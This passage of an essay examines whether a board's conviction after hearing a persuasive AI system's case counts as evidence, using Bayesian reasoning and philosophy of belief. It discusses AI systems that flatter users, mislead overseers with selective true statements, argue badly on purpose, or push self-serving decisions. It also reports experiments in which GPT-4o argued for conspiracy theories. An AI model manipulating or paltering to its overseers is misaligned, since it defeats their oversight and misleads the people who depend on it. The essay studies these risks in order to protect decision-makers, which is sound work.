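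A cause of a belief can also be a reason for it, but it need not be. In *You just believe that because*, Roger White (2010), a philosopher at MIT, thinks that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies his belief, whereas Cohen's choice of university caused his belief without justifying it. White thinks the worry about a belief like Cohen's comes from something else, such as learning that intelligent people disagree, and that discovering the belief's cause is not a special reason for doubt.

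Ronald Dworkin thought that if you have good evidence for a belief, you can count yourself lucky that your upbringing inclined you towards it. Katia Vavova rejects this in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016). She points out that if she learned that a hypnotist had made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt it, even though the hypnotist has nothing to do with the government of Maine. But she doesn't think that every accidental cause is a reason for doubt, because every belief has accidental causes.

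She uses a story about an experiment to separate the harmful causes from the harmless ones. You watch a short video and then read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the researchers write to say that they hid subliminal cues in half the volunteers' videos. Everyone who saw the cues interpreted the data the way the cues inclined them to, and found the data compelling. The researchers won't tell you which video you saw. You can't reason that because pet therapy works and you believe it works, you must have been lucky. The experimenter knows that someone might conceivably have primed her too, but she may dismiss the thought. For her it is only a possibility, whereas you have a 50 per cent chance of having been primed.

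Vavova makes the same point with two conversations over coffee. In one, a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats. In the other, she confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, and she won't say how it landed. Only the confession makes it likely that you are mistaken about the world around you.

The objection about 2 + 2 = 5 is like the remark about vats, because thinking about superhuman persuaders gives the director no new reason to believe she has added wrongly. She would be in the volunteer's position only if she learned, for example, that an executive had tossed a coin to choose the system's side and that in earlier trials the system had convinced nearly everyone of whatever it argued.

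According to Vavova, you must lower your confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that you set aside the belief itself and the arguments and evidence for it. The director therefore can't defend her conviction by reviewing the system's case and finding it convincing again. Cohen has to lose confidence by this standard, because he thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, and one of them must have misled its students. If he had known Harvard's professors were charismatic and Oxford's were dull, he might have had a reason to trust Oxford. A director could likewise keep her conviction if she had independent evidence that the system is much more persuasive when it argues for truths.

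Because the nine directors all agree, their trouble is harder to explain as disagreement. White discusses a version of Cohen's story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would have rejected the distinction. White accepts that Cohen should still worry, and attributes this to the disagreement there would have been. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, the lack of dissent would be no comfort. This seems true of the board too, since when one system has convinced nine people, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the conviction of any one of them.

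### Must the board prove that it isn't captured?

On a stricter principle, you must lower your confidence unless you have good independent reason to think you are not mistaken. White and Vavova both reject this principle because it leads to scepticism. Nobody has independent evidence that she isn't a brain in a vat, since any evidence she gave would come from the experiences in question. Vavova imagines a Cohen whose every belief rests on his belief about sentences. To judge whether he was likely to be wrong, he would have to set aside everything he believed, which would leave him nothing to judge with. She thinks he need not revise his belief. Arithmetic is nearly as basic, because the director could hardly work out her chance of being wrong about 2 + 2 without counting anything.

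But the board can limit the stricter principle to convictions that the system produced. This doesn't lead to scepticism, because the directors can still judge the system by everything else they know, such as the laboratory's results and the record of the system's past forecasts. The stricter principle seems better for an overseer. Under Vavova's principle, a board could remain more confident by testing its adviser less, because a board that had never tested it might have no particular evidence of capture and so no reason to doubt itself.

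When the system could overturn a belief but did not produce it, the burden should be on the case against the belief. Jeremy Fantl goes furthest in defending this kind of view. In his *Precis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy meets an argument that Oswald was acting under orders. Every step seems compelling and she can't find the flaw, but Fantl holds that she should not be willing to lose confidence. Alexander similarly refused to revise his beliefs about the Bronze Age, but his reason was that he knew he was gullible, while Fantl's is that she knows Oswald acted alone.

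If Fantl is right, a director could keep believing that smoking is harmful even if the system argued that it's harmless and she couldn't answer the argument. She can't defend her conviction about publishing in the same way, because only the system's case suggests that she knows publishing is right.

The distinction between producing a belief and leaving it alone becomes less clear the longer a board works with a persuasive system. After two years, the system has either given a director each of her beliefs about the company or could have changed it and didn't. Suppose she once knew ten facts about the safety tests, five favourable and five not, and the system has talked her out of the unfavourable five. Each remaining belief is as well founded as before, but together they mislead her because the system chose which of the ten she would keep.

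### What undermines a belief

Clarke-Doane and Baras can answer the objection with their principle that evidence undermines a belief only by giving reason to think it insensitive or unsafe. The director learned her sums by counting, and a system's eloquence gives her no reason to think that counting could easily have misled her. Smoking's defenders could not easily have misled her either, because if smoking had been harmless, researchers would not have found more cancer among smokers. Learning that the system is skilled enough to argue either side about publishing doesn't by itself undermine her conviction that she should publish. Learning that a coin toss chose the system's side does undermine it, because the belief is then probably unsafe. Learning that an executive would have had the system argue for publishing whatever the tests showed also undermines it, because the belief is then insensitive.

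These verdicts depend on what the directors have reason to think, which may differ from what happened. If the executive tossed the coin and told nobody, the directors' conviction is unsafe, but they have no evidence against it. If they hear a false rumour of a coin toss, their conviction may be safe, but they should still lose confidence until someone has checked. The principle can also show that a belief isn't undermined, but it can't show that one is. For example, Ernie has reason to think that his belief about the rubbish chute is insensitive, but he may still keep it.

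Other philosophers think that some evidence undermines a belief without casting doubt on its safety or sensitivity. Suppose a school's founder permanently fixed its syllabus on the advice of an astrologer, who read it off the positions of the planets. A pupil there believes her teacher that 2,021 isn't prime. The planets could not easily have been in different positions, and 2,021 could not have been prime, so her belief looks both safe and sensitive. But if she finds out about the astrologer, she should surely worry. Defenders of the principle could answer that she now has reason to expect falsehoods elsewhere on the syllabus, and so to doubt that her belief is safe, if safety also depends on avoiding errors about other claims.

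Explanationists avoid this dispute by considering whether the facts explain the belief. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, hold roughly that if you think your beliefs about a subject neither explain the facts nor are explained by them, you are committed to giving those beliefs up. Bogardus (2016) defends a related view in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*. An astrologer led the pupil to believe that 2,021 isn't prime, and the fact that it is 43 × 47 plays no part in explaining that belief.

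This view treats the two cases differently. The director believes that smoking kills because it killed people, researchers counted the deaths, and she read about the results. A persuader she never listened to is no part of that explanation, however skilled it is. Her conviction about publishing is sound if the system favoured publishing because of what its analysis found, but not if it did so because of an instruction. The council's belief is also sound, because the engineer's measurements explain it and the haulage firm's failed attempt to bribe her doesn't.

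A future event can't explain a present belief, so predictions need an extra allowance. Alvin Goldman addressed this in his 1967 causal theory of knowledge. If a man tells you on Sunday that he intends to go into town on Monday, his intention explains both your belief and his trip, and you can know that he will go. Similarly, the model's abilities might explain both the system's forecast and what happens after publication.

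Explanationism has two difficulties that matter to the board. First, many philosophers who believe in moral facts think those facts don't cause anything. If they are right, moral facts don't explain any adviser's view about how much risk is acceptable, and the theory would rule out the most honest advice along with the worst. Second, explanation comes in degrees. A system told to argue for publishing would still cite genuine test results whenever they helped, so the facts would partly explain the directors' conviction. To find out whether that partial explanation matters, the directors would need to know what the system would have used if the results had been bad, and whether that would have convinced them just as well.

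### The versions that survive

| Version of the test: the conviction is suspect if... | What it wrongly condemns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| some persuader could convince the listener of the opposite | Everything, including 2 + 2 = 4 | Nothing |
| the persuader who produced it could have produced the contrary conviction | Most of what children learn at school, and the honest engineer's advice | Any persuader who can argue only one side |
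| that persuader could easily have argued the opposite, with the facts unchanged, and the listener would have believed it | Advice from an engineer whom someone nearly bribed | The haulage firm's advocate, who would never have argued the other side |
| that persuader would have argued for the claim even if it had been false, and the listener would have believed it | Good predictions that a rare, undetectable flaw could have upset | A lucky belief about arithmetic or morality |

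Only the last two versions survive the objection, and a board needs both. If it considered only how easily the system could have argued the opposite, it would miss an executive who always wanted to publish. If it considered only what the system would have argued had publishing been wrong, it might miss a coin toss that decided what the directors believe about acceptable risk, because a moral principle perhaps could not have been false. Both versions also need the exceptions in the table, so a director whose conviction fails the test should then consider whether she is dealing with a near-bribe, a freak flaw or something more ordinary.

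Her question to her colleagues was about what the system could have done, so by itself it isn't a reason to give up the conviction, though it may be a reason to investigate. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an accidental influence makes a person uneasy but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that the person then has a practical reason, but not an obligation, to do something that might settle the worry. That seems about right for most beliefs. The directors have a stronger reason, because they can't undo the vote and could easily ask who told the system which side to take.

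## How much evidence does being convinced provide?

A director who finds out how the system came to argue for publishing still has to decide how much of her confidence to keep. Sensitivity and safety are little help with that, because a belief either meets each condition or fails it. Probability theory is more useful because it can measure how strong the evidence is.

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability after learning something new, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with a probability of 75 per cent has odds of 3 to 1, because it is three times as likely to be true as false. To revise the odds, multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new observation is if the claim is true than if it is false:

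new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a director thinks publishing the weights is as likely to be right as wrong, so her odds are 1 to 1. Then she learns something that is four times as probable if publishing is right as if it is wrong. Her new odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If she had started at 10 per cent, with odds of 1 to 9, the same news would have raised her odds only to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. News that is equally probable either way would not change her confidence, and news that is less probable if publishing is right would lower it.

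### The ratio for "I was convinced"

In the directors' case, the observation is that the system argued for publishing and the listener came away convinced. Its likelihood ratio depends on three numbers:

- *a* is the chance that the system argues for whichever side is true.
- *sT* is its success rate when it argues for a truth.
- *sF* is its success rate when it argues for a falsehood.

If publishing is right, the system argues for it with probability *a* and then convinces her with probability *sT*, so the observation has a probability of *a* × *sT*. If publishing is wrong, the system can argue for it only by taking the false side. It does that with probability 1 − *a*, and then convinces her with probability *sF*, which makes (1 − *a*) × *sF*. Dividing one by the other gives:

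likelihood ratio = (*a* × *sT*) / ((1 − *a*) × *sF*)

This holds only if the system treats the claim and its denial alike, so that the three numbers are the same whether publishing is right or wrong. A system that was much better at spotting benefits than dangers would break that assumption. The director must also have heard only one side, since hearing an opponent as well would be a different observation. And the ratio is based only on the fact that she was convinced, not on the details of the case.

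The formula has two parts. The first, *a* / (1 − *a*), depends on how the system came to take its side. The second, *sT* / *sF*, is the system's truth advantage, meaning how much more often it succeeds with truths than with falsehoods.

### Choosing a side and arguing for it

Suppose the system convinces the directors nine times in ten whichever side it argues, and an executive chose its side by tossing a coin. Then *sT* and *sF* are both 0.9, *a* is 0.5, and the ratio is 1. The directors' conviction is therefore no evidence for either side, and they should go back to what they thought before the fortnight.

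Now suppose the system analysed the question and argued for its own answer instead of a side chosen for it, and that its answers to questions of this kind are right 95 per cent of the time. It still has a 90 per cent chance of convincing the director, whether its answer is true or false. The ratio is now (0.95 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9), which is 19, so a director who started at even odds should be 95 per cent sure. The system could have convinced the director of the opposite just as easily as before, but it would rarely have argued for the wrong side.

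In that case all the evidence comes from the system's choice of side. A director who skipped the fortnight and read only a one-line note that the system recommended publishing would have the same reason to be 95 per cent sure. So would a director who heard the whole case and wasn't convinced, because the system fails to convince people as often when it argues for a truth as when it argues for a falsehood. A conviction like this works as testimony, the philosophers' term for learning something from another person's word. Most patients trust a pharmacist this way, and they would be no better informed if she were more persuasive.

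However, the strength of testimony as evidence depends on the speaker's record. If the board thinks *a* is 0.95 when it is really 0.5, the board will treat being convinced as strong evidence when it is no evidence at all. *a* can also be below 0.5. A system that argued for the true side only one time in five, perhaps because it gained most from the decisions that were worst for the company, would have a ratio of one quarter, so being convinced by it should make a director less confident in its conclusion.

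Probability also works better than sensitivity for claims that could not have been false. The tutor who tossed a coin to decide whether to teach that 2,021 is prime gave his pupil a belief that was sensitive by default. But a pupil who can't yet factorise 2,021 may be unsure whether it is prime. For her, the coin was as likely to produce the false lesson as the true one, so if the tutor would have taught either equally well, her conviction has a ratio of 1.

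The haulage firm's advocate always argues for the lorries, whether or not the bridge can bear them. Her choice of side is therefore equally probable in both cases and cancels out, which leaves only *sT* / *sF*. If she convinces the council 90 per cent of the time when the bridge is sound and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 1.5. Councillors who started at even odds should end up 60 per cent sure that the bridge is sound.

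The calculation also works backwards. A director who began at even odds and is now 95 per cent sure, purely because of the system's case, is giving her conviction a ratio of 19. If the system would have argued for publishing either way, she is assuming that it convinces people nineteen times as often when publishing is right as when it is wrong. That would be true if, for example, it convinced people of 95 per cent of truths and only 5 per cent of falsehoods. Experimenters can measure such rates. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models were more persuasive when arguing for the truth, though this depended strongly on how confident the listeners were.

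Nine convinced directors may provide little more evidence than one, because they all heard the same case and a flaw that one of them missed could easily have escaped the others. If all nine would always have reacted alike, their convictions together have the same ratio as one. If their convictions were independent, nine ratios of 1.5 would combine to about 38, enough to move even odds to 97 per cent.

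### When the case fails to convince

If being convinced is evidence for a claim, hearing the case and not being convinced must be evidence against it. The haulage firm's advocate fails to convince the councillors about 10 per cent of sound bridges and 40 per cent of weak ones. Her failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, and should lower their confidence that a bridge is sound from 50 per cent to 20.

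| Persuader | *sT* | *sF* | Listener who began at 50%, if convinced | The same listener, if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debater whose side a coin decided | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| Engineer who argues for her own findings, which are right 95% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 95% | 95% |
| Advocate who always argues for the lorries | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| More skilled advocate who always argues for the lorries | 0.99 | 0.95 | 51% | 17% |

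The more skilled advocate's success is almost no evidence that she is right, but her rare failures are still informative. A board that remains unconvinced after two weeks with a superb persuader has probably learned more about the truth of the persuader's claim than one that gives in.

In Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners' Dilemma*, the economist Bryan Caplan offers a rule of thumb that an article arguing for a claim should make you believe it less if the evidence is weaker than you expected. One of the cleverest people he knows keeps sending him links in favour of "social justice", and he says he thinks less of the movement as a result. He reasons that if even this friend can't defend it well, it probably has no merit.

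Caplan's readers raised good objections. One asked what he would conclude if a fool sent him the same link. An argument's merits don't depend on who sends it, but the reader can also infer something about the arguments he hasn't seen. That inference is much weaker when the sender wouldn't have found them anyway. Another reader, Peter Gerdes, answered that people hardly ever make the best case they can, and that what they post on social media has more to do with their standing among their friends. That seems right about social media. It applies less to an AI system told to make the strongest case it can, although a system that knew how the board reasoned could deliberately argue badly for the side it opposed.

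### Are clever arguers worth listening to?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, made the best-known case that some arguments are worth nothing as evidence. In *The Bottom Line*, he imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Some signs help indicate which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more likely to appear on a box with a diamond. A clever arguer offers his services to the owners, and the owner of box B bids more. The arguer writes his conclusion, that box B contains the diamond, at the bottom of a sheet of paper. He then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out the signs that favour A.

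Yudkowsky argues that the conclusion on that paper is evidence only of which owner paid more, and that nothing the arguer writes above it can change how often such a conclusion is true. He contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer who lists the signs of both boxes, works out the probabilities, and only then writes at the bottom that she gives box B an 85 per cent chance. If the signs had been different, she would have written a different number.

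The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that making a convincing argument is hard. For many false claims, a clever arguer with ordinary resources can't make one. So if his argument convinces you, you have learned that someone of his ability could make a convincing argument for the claim, which is more likely if the claim is true. dkl9 adds that "you're convinced by the wrong things" if it is usually easy to convince you of falsehoods.

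The two writers mostly discuss different halves of the formula. Yudkowsky is right that the hired arguer's choice of side is no evidence, at least if the owners can't read the signs themselves. He allows that owners with a good case might be more willing to hire someone, or that owners who fear their box is empty might bid higher. The reply concerns *sT* / *sF*, which can exceed 1 even when the arguer's choice of side is no evidence. Yudkowsky also warns against throwing out every argument from a clever arguer. If the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, he says, it is probably still daytime.

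Which of them is right about the nine directors depends on how far the system's resources exceed ordinary ones. A hired lawyer with a weak case may find nothing that would fool a careful board, but a much more capable system might always find something. The second half of the formula would then shrink towards 1 as well.

### The book that always convinces

In *On self-deception*, a user of the discussion site LessWrong imagines an extreme case. He asks a superintelligent AI for a library of books written for him personally, each designed to convince him of a different religious position even though he knows the book is meant to manipulate him. The positions range from Christianity and atheism to Zoroastrianism. He rolls dice to choose a book, reads the one on Zoroastrianism and becomes a Zoroastrian.

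A sceptical friend points out to the believer that if the dice had chosen Zeus, he would now believe in Zeus. The believer agrees, but says that he would then have been wrong, and that by luck he picked the right book. He also suggests that the true god might have interfered with the dice. That amounts to claiming that *a* is a little higher than chance, but a follower of any other god could say the same.

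The first reply to the post gives the standard answer. If you believe before opening the book that it will be incredibly compelling whether or not Zoroastrianism is true, then finding it so should not change your mind, because that was just as likely if the religion were false. In the formula, *sT* and *sF* are both close to 1 and the dice are fair, so the ratio is about 1.

Being convinced by the book should not make the reader more confident in Zoroastrianism, even though, as the post's author objects, the book might contain a valid argument. The AI would need no tricks if the religion were true, so the chance that the book is sound is at least as high as the chance that the religion is true. Suppose the reader gave the religion a 5 per cent chance to begin with. If it is true, the book convinces him with a valid argument, and if it is false, with a trick. He ends up convinced either way,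 so the chance that he has read a valid argument is still 5 per cent.

One commenter raised a subtler objection by comparing the books to playing cards. Learning that a card is black gives you no reason to think it's an ace, but learning that it's the ace of spades does. Similarly, knowing that the library contains a compelling book for every religion gives you no reason to favour any of them, but reading one of the books might. The commenter then noticed that the comparison fails, because once you know the card is the ace of spades, you know it isn't any other card, whereas reading the Zoroastrian book gives you no reason to think the other books are less compelling.

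The author has a better point when he compares the library to a book that proves Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The writer of that book also knew the conclusion before starting and wrote every page to convince the reader, yet the theorem is true. But the reader and other mathematicians can check a proof line by line. A bogus proof would very probably fail, so passing the check has a high likelihood ratio, however the proof came to be written. The Zoroastrian's only check is his own sense that the reasoning is sound, and the AI designed its book to produce that sense.

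The same goes for the pupil who multiplies 43 by 47 herself and gets 2,021. She doesn't need to know her tutor's success rates or whether he tossed a coin. If a director can check part of the system's case this way, the formula for being convinced applies only to the rest.

All this assumes that a reader can finish such a book and still work out what his conviction is worth. Another commenter doubted that people can keep following Bayes' rule when something is deliberately trying to make them break it. A reader might remember that the book would have convinced him anyway and no longer care, like the Zoroastrian at the end of the dialogue, when he tells his friend that he is possessed by demons.

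### What experts may lose

When an expert finds an argument in her own field convincing, that is usually a fairly good sign that it is right, because she can spot most bad arguments there. This lets experts take strange new ideas seriously and sometimes accept them, which accounts for a good deal of intellectual progress. Laypeople are warier of surprising arguments, and they are partly right to be, since it isn't hard to convince them of something false.

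Some people therefore worry that very persuasive AI systems could put experts in the laypeople's position. Suppose that human colleagues convince a toxicologist of 80 per cent of the truths they argue for and 10 per cent of the falsehoods, a ratio of 8. An AI system that always argues for the side its user chooses convinces her of 95 per cent of truths and 80 per cent of falsehoods, a ratio of about 1.2. In this invented example, the system convinces her more often of both truths and falsehoods, but her being convinced is much weaker evidence that a claim is true. If she realised this, she might stop changing her mind at all and so miss new ideas that were true.

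One objection is that by then there will be no human experts left to protect, since an AI system that persuasive would probably know more than any human. It might know more than the toxicologist, but her judgement would still matter. Whoever oversees the system has to decide whether to accept its advice, and its knowledge helps them only if it argues for what it knows to be true. The objection also assumes that persuasiveness and knowledge will grow together, which is likely but not certain. Even if they do, the toxicologist would be taking the system's word when she is convinced, and she would need some way to check its track record.

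### Conditioning on the speaker's strategy

A listener who knows how a persuader chooses what to say can often learn from him even though he is biased. Yudkowsky explains how in Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, using the example of a biased coin. The coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and you think it is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone tosses it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, because it depends on why the person tossing it chose to report those three tosses.

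- If he decided before tossing the coin to report those three, each head doubles the odds, which makes 8 to 1, or 89 per cent.
- If he always reports every head, the other seven tosses were tails. The odds are then 1 to 16 against a coin that favours heads, or about 6 per cent.
- If he wants you to believe the coin favours heads, and always names three heads picked at random when there are at least three, you have learned only that there were three or more. That is nearly certain with a coin that favours heads and happens about 70 per cent of the time with the other, so the probability is about 59 per cent.

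He made the same true statement each time, so a listener who takes it at face value will be 89 per cent sure in every case. A persuader can mislead people this way without lying.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show host hides money behind one of three doors. You choose door 1, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. If he always opens an empty door that you didn't choose, you should switch to door 3, which has a two-thirds chance of hiding the money. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when you have already picked the money, you should stay. So you should consider both that door 2 is empty and that this host chose to show it to you.

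He warns readers not to use this as an excuse to ignore any argument they dislike. Someone who knows a subject well has usually heard the best arguments on both sides, so a one-sided speech gives her no reason to suspect that there is evidence she hasn't seen. Someone hearing about a subject for the first time, and from only one side, should be much more careful.

A listener can allow for a one-sided speaker by asking how much he would have found to say if he were wrong. In the comments on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence*, Yudkowsky says her confidence in box B should start at 50 per cent and rise with each point the arguer makes, because each one rules out the possibility that he had fewer. When he says "Therefore", her confidence should drop sharply, because she learns he has no more points. Another commenter explained why knowing he is biased shouldn't lower her starting point. If lightning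 killed the arguer just after he announced which box he favoured, she should still think the two boxes about equally likely.

Suppose the directors' system could find five good points for publishing if publishing is right but only three if it is wrong, and it always makes every point it can. Its first three points should not move a director who knows this. A fourth point would show her that publishing is right, and stopping after the third would show her that it is wrong. In practice, directors don't know how many good points to expect, and by the second week they may just be impressed that there were so many.

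In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) study how far this kind of scepticism can go when advisers have a stake in a decision and can provide information that the decision-maker can verify. If she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the advisers' interests, she may get all the relevant information from them even if they don't compete, because she can treat whatever an adviser leaves out as something he would rather she didn't know. If she is unsophisticated or badly informed, even competition between advisers isn't generally enough. The nine directors are closer to the second case, because they can't verify some of the system's analyses and may not know what it wants.

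### The prosecutor and the judge

A persuader can benefit even when the listener reasons perfectly and knows what the persuader is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants only to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

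With no investigation, the judge would acquit everybody, since only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict that 30 per cent. The prosecutor gets more convictions by designing an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 people are innocent, but she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so she convicts them all. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

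So the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce this result. Her beliefs are correct throughout. In 60 of every 100 cases she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and in the other 40 she thinks there is no chance, which averages out at 30 per cent. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can spread out a rational listener's beliefs, but their average must always equal what the listener believed at the start. The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts once the chance of guilt reaches 50 per cent, and he can push many cases just up to that threshold.

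The prosecutor resembles the advocate who always argues for one side, with an *sT* of 1 and an *sF* of 3/7. The judge's reaction therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which is exactly enough to raise the probability of guilt from 30 per cent to 50. His investigation has to reveal some of the truth, because one that pointed to guilt for everyone would have a ratio of 1 and she would ignore it. But it doesn't reduce the number of mistakes she makes. Without an investigation she would wrongly acquit 30 people in every 100, and with his she wrongly convicts 30.

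A board can limit a persuader of this kind by requiring more confidence before the board acts. Suppose that publishing is right for 30 per cent of models, and that a system that wants every model published designs the safety tests. If the directors vote to publish whenever they are at least 50 per cent sure, the system can get 60 of every 100 models published, half of them wrongly. If they insist on being 90 per cent sure, it can get only about 33 published, about three of them wrongly. A high standard makes sense anyway when publication is irreversible.

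The prosecutor can't hide an unwelcome result once he has it, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation. Kamenica (2019) describes the theory as covering decision-makers who understand how someone generated their information and respond to it rationally. Under these conditions a persuader can change what listeners do, but he can't on average raise their confidence in what he argues for. So if a system reliably makes people sure of whatever it argues, true or false, either they are wrong about how it chooses its side and its evidence, or they are reasoning badly. If they knew the system would have convinced them either way, and fully accounted for this, they would return to their earlier beliefs.

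### An ideal listener and a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. Its simulations pair a chatbot with a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. The user starts undecided between two claims, one of them true, and in each of 100 rounds she tells the chatbot which one she leans towards. In some rounds the chatbot picks one of its facts at random and reports it honestly. In the others it is sycophantic and says whatever will most encourage her stated opinion, even if it has to make something up. The chatbot aims only to agree with her, not to convince her of either claim.

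The simulation counts a conversation as a catastrophe if the user ever becomes 99 per cent sure of the false claim. A user who believes the chatbot is impartial almost never becomes that sure if she is right, but does so half the time if it always flatters her. Flattering her in even one round out of ten raises the rate significantly. A chatbot that can use only true facts, but chooses the ones that suit her, does less damage than one that invents facts, though it still misleads some users.

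A user who suspects flattery has a far lower rate of catastrophes. She starts with no idea how sycophantic the chatbot is and works it out from its answers. When the chatbot flatters her in 10 to 50 per cent of rounds, her rate is still significantly higher than that of a user with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent the rate falls, because constant flattery is easy to notice. Flattery that uses only true facts is harder for her to detect and misleads her more often than flattery that uses invented ones.

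Chandra and colleagues compare this with the prosecutor, who also benefits even though the judge knows his strategy. But a suspicious user who reaches a false belief has mostly been unlucky, just as a fair doctor with a good test will sometimes misdiagnose a patient. If her initial view of how common each degree of sycophancy is is correct, it follows from probability theory that, averaged over all those chatbots, she can become 99 per cent sure of the false claim in at most about one conversation in 99. This limit does not apply to a user who wrongly believes that her chatbot is impartial.

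Real users may also fail to act on their suspicions. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant whose chatbot led him to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who came to think he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

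## Do AI persuaders convince people of falsehoods as easily as of truths?

Researchers usually measure a persuader's truth advantage with an assigned-side trial, in which the persuader argues a randomly chosen side. Because the side is random, the choice is no evidence of which side is true, so being persuaded is evidence only to the extent that the persuader is more convincing when arguing for the truth.

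### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Many chose the assassination of President Kennedy or the origins of Covid-19. Only people who gave their theory between a 25 and a 75 per cent chance of being true went on to exchange up to ten messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

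In the first of three experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed and allowed it to lie. Belief fell by an average of 12.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when it argued against a theory and rose by 13.7 when it argued for one, a difference small enough to be chance. One participant began by giving a 49 per cent chance to the theory that governments spray chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and ended the conversation at 99. The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place, which made almost no difference. Belief fell by 12.9 points when it argued against a theory and rose by 11.9 when it argued for one.

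If most of these theories are false, GPT-4o was on average no more persuasive when arguing for the truth. But in the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory shifted by at least 40 points, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Shifts of 10 or 20 points were more common in the second group.

Someone who starts near 50 out of 100 has to move about 40 points to become nearly sure, and roughly that much certainty is needed to act on a belief. If only shifts that large count as being convinced, GPT-4o convinced people twice as often when it argued against the conspiracy theories as when it argued for them. That likelihood ratio of 2 would take a listener from even odds to 67 per cent confidence that the system is right. If a shift of 10 points is enough, the ratio is below 1. So a complete change of mind may be some evidence that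 such a system is right, but a slight change is not. Costello and colleagues examined the large shifts only after they had the data, though, so somebody should repeat the experiment before a board relies on this result.

The listeners' impressions would have misled them. They rated GPT-4o's arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than its arguments against them (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8), and said they had learned more from the arguments in favor. Their trust in AI also rose more after the conversations that promoted a theory. This may be because people had picked theories they half believed, so a model arguing for a theory was agreeing with them.

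### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers also told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then lowered belief by 11.2 points when it argued against a theory, about as much as before, but raised belief by only 4.8 points when it argued for one.

Part of the drop occurred because the model made no real attempt to promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. The researchers read 60 of these and found that it often started by supporting the theory, then began arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. But even when the researchers compared only theories that the model would argue both for and against, the true side kept an advantage of about 3 points.

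The instruction did not stop the model from misleading people. The researchers had another AI system with internet access check all 95,705 factual claims. In the third experiment, GPT-4o's claims for conspiracy theories scored an average of 90 out of 100 for accuracy, and its claims against them scored 91, but belief in the theories still rose. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conspiracy-promoting conversations with the most accurate claims also raised belief, by 13.4 and 9.7 points.

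Psychologists call it paltering when someone uses true statements to create a false impression. An AI system might truthfully tell the nine directors that outside testers found no way to use the model to make a weapon, but not mention that the testers had only one afternoon. The person who reported only the coin tosses that came up heads did the same thing. If the board hired fact-checkers to go through the system's case line by line, they would find no false statements, because the problem would be what the system had left out.

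The researchers then told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have given them false information, and a second AI assistant corrected the false claims in another conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The second experiment gave a similar result.

These listeners were persuaded one way and then the other on the same question in about half an hour, which is close to what the director asked about. But an announcement that they had been deceived helped the second assistant. People who have just learned this will naturally lean the other way, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the corrections. It is still good news that the new beliefs were so easy to undo, but the directors can't count on anyone to tell them that they need correcting.

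### Questions with a right answer

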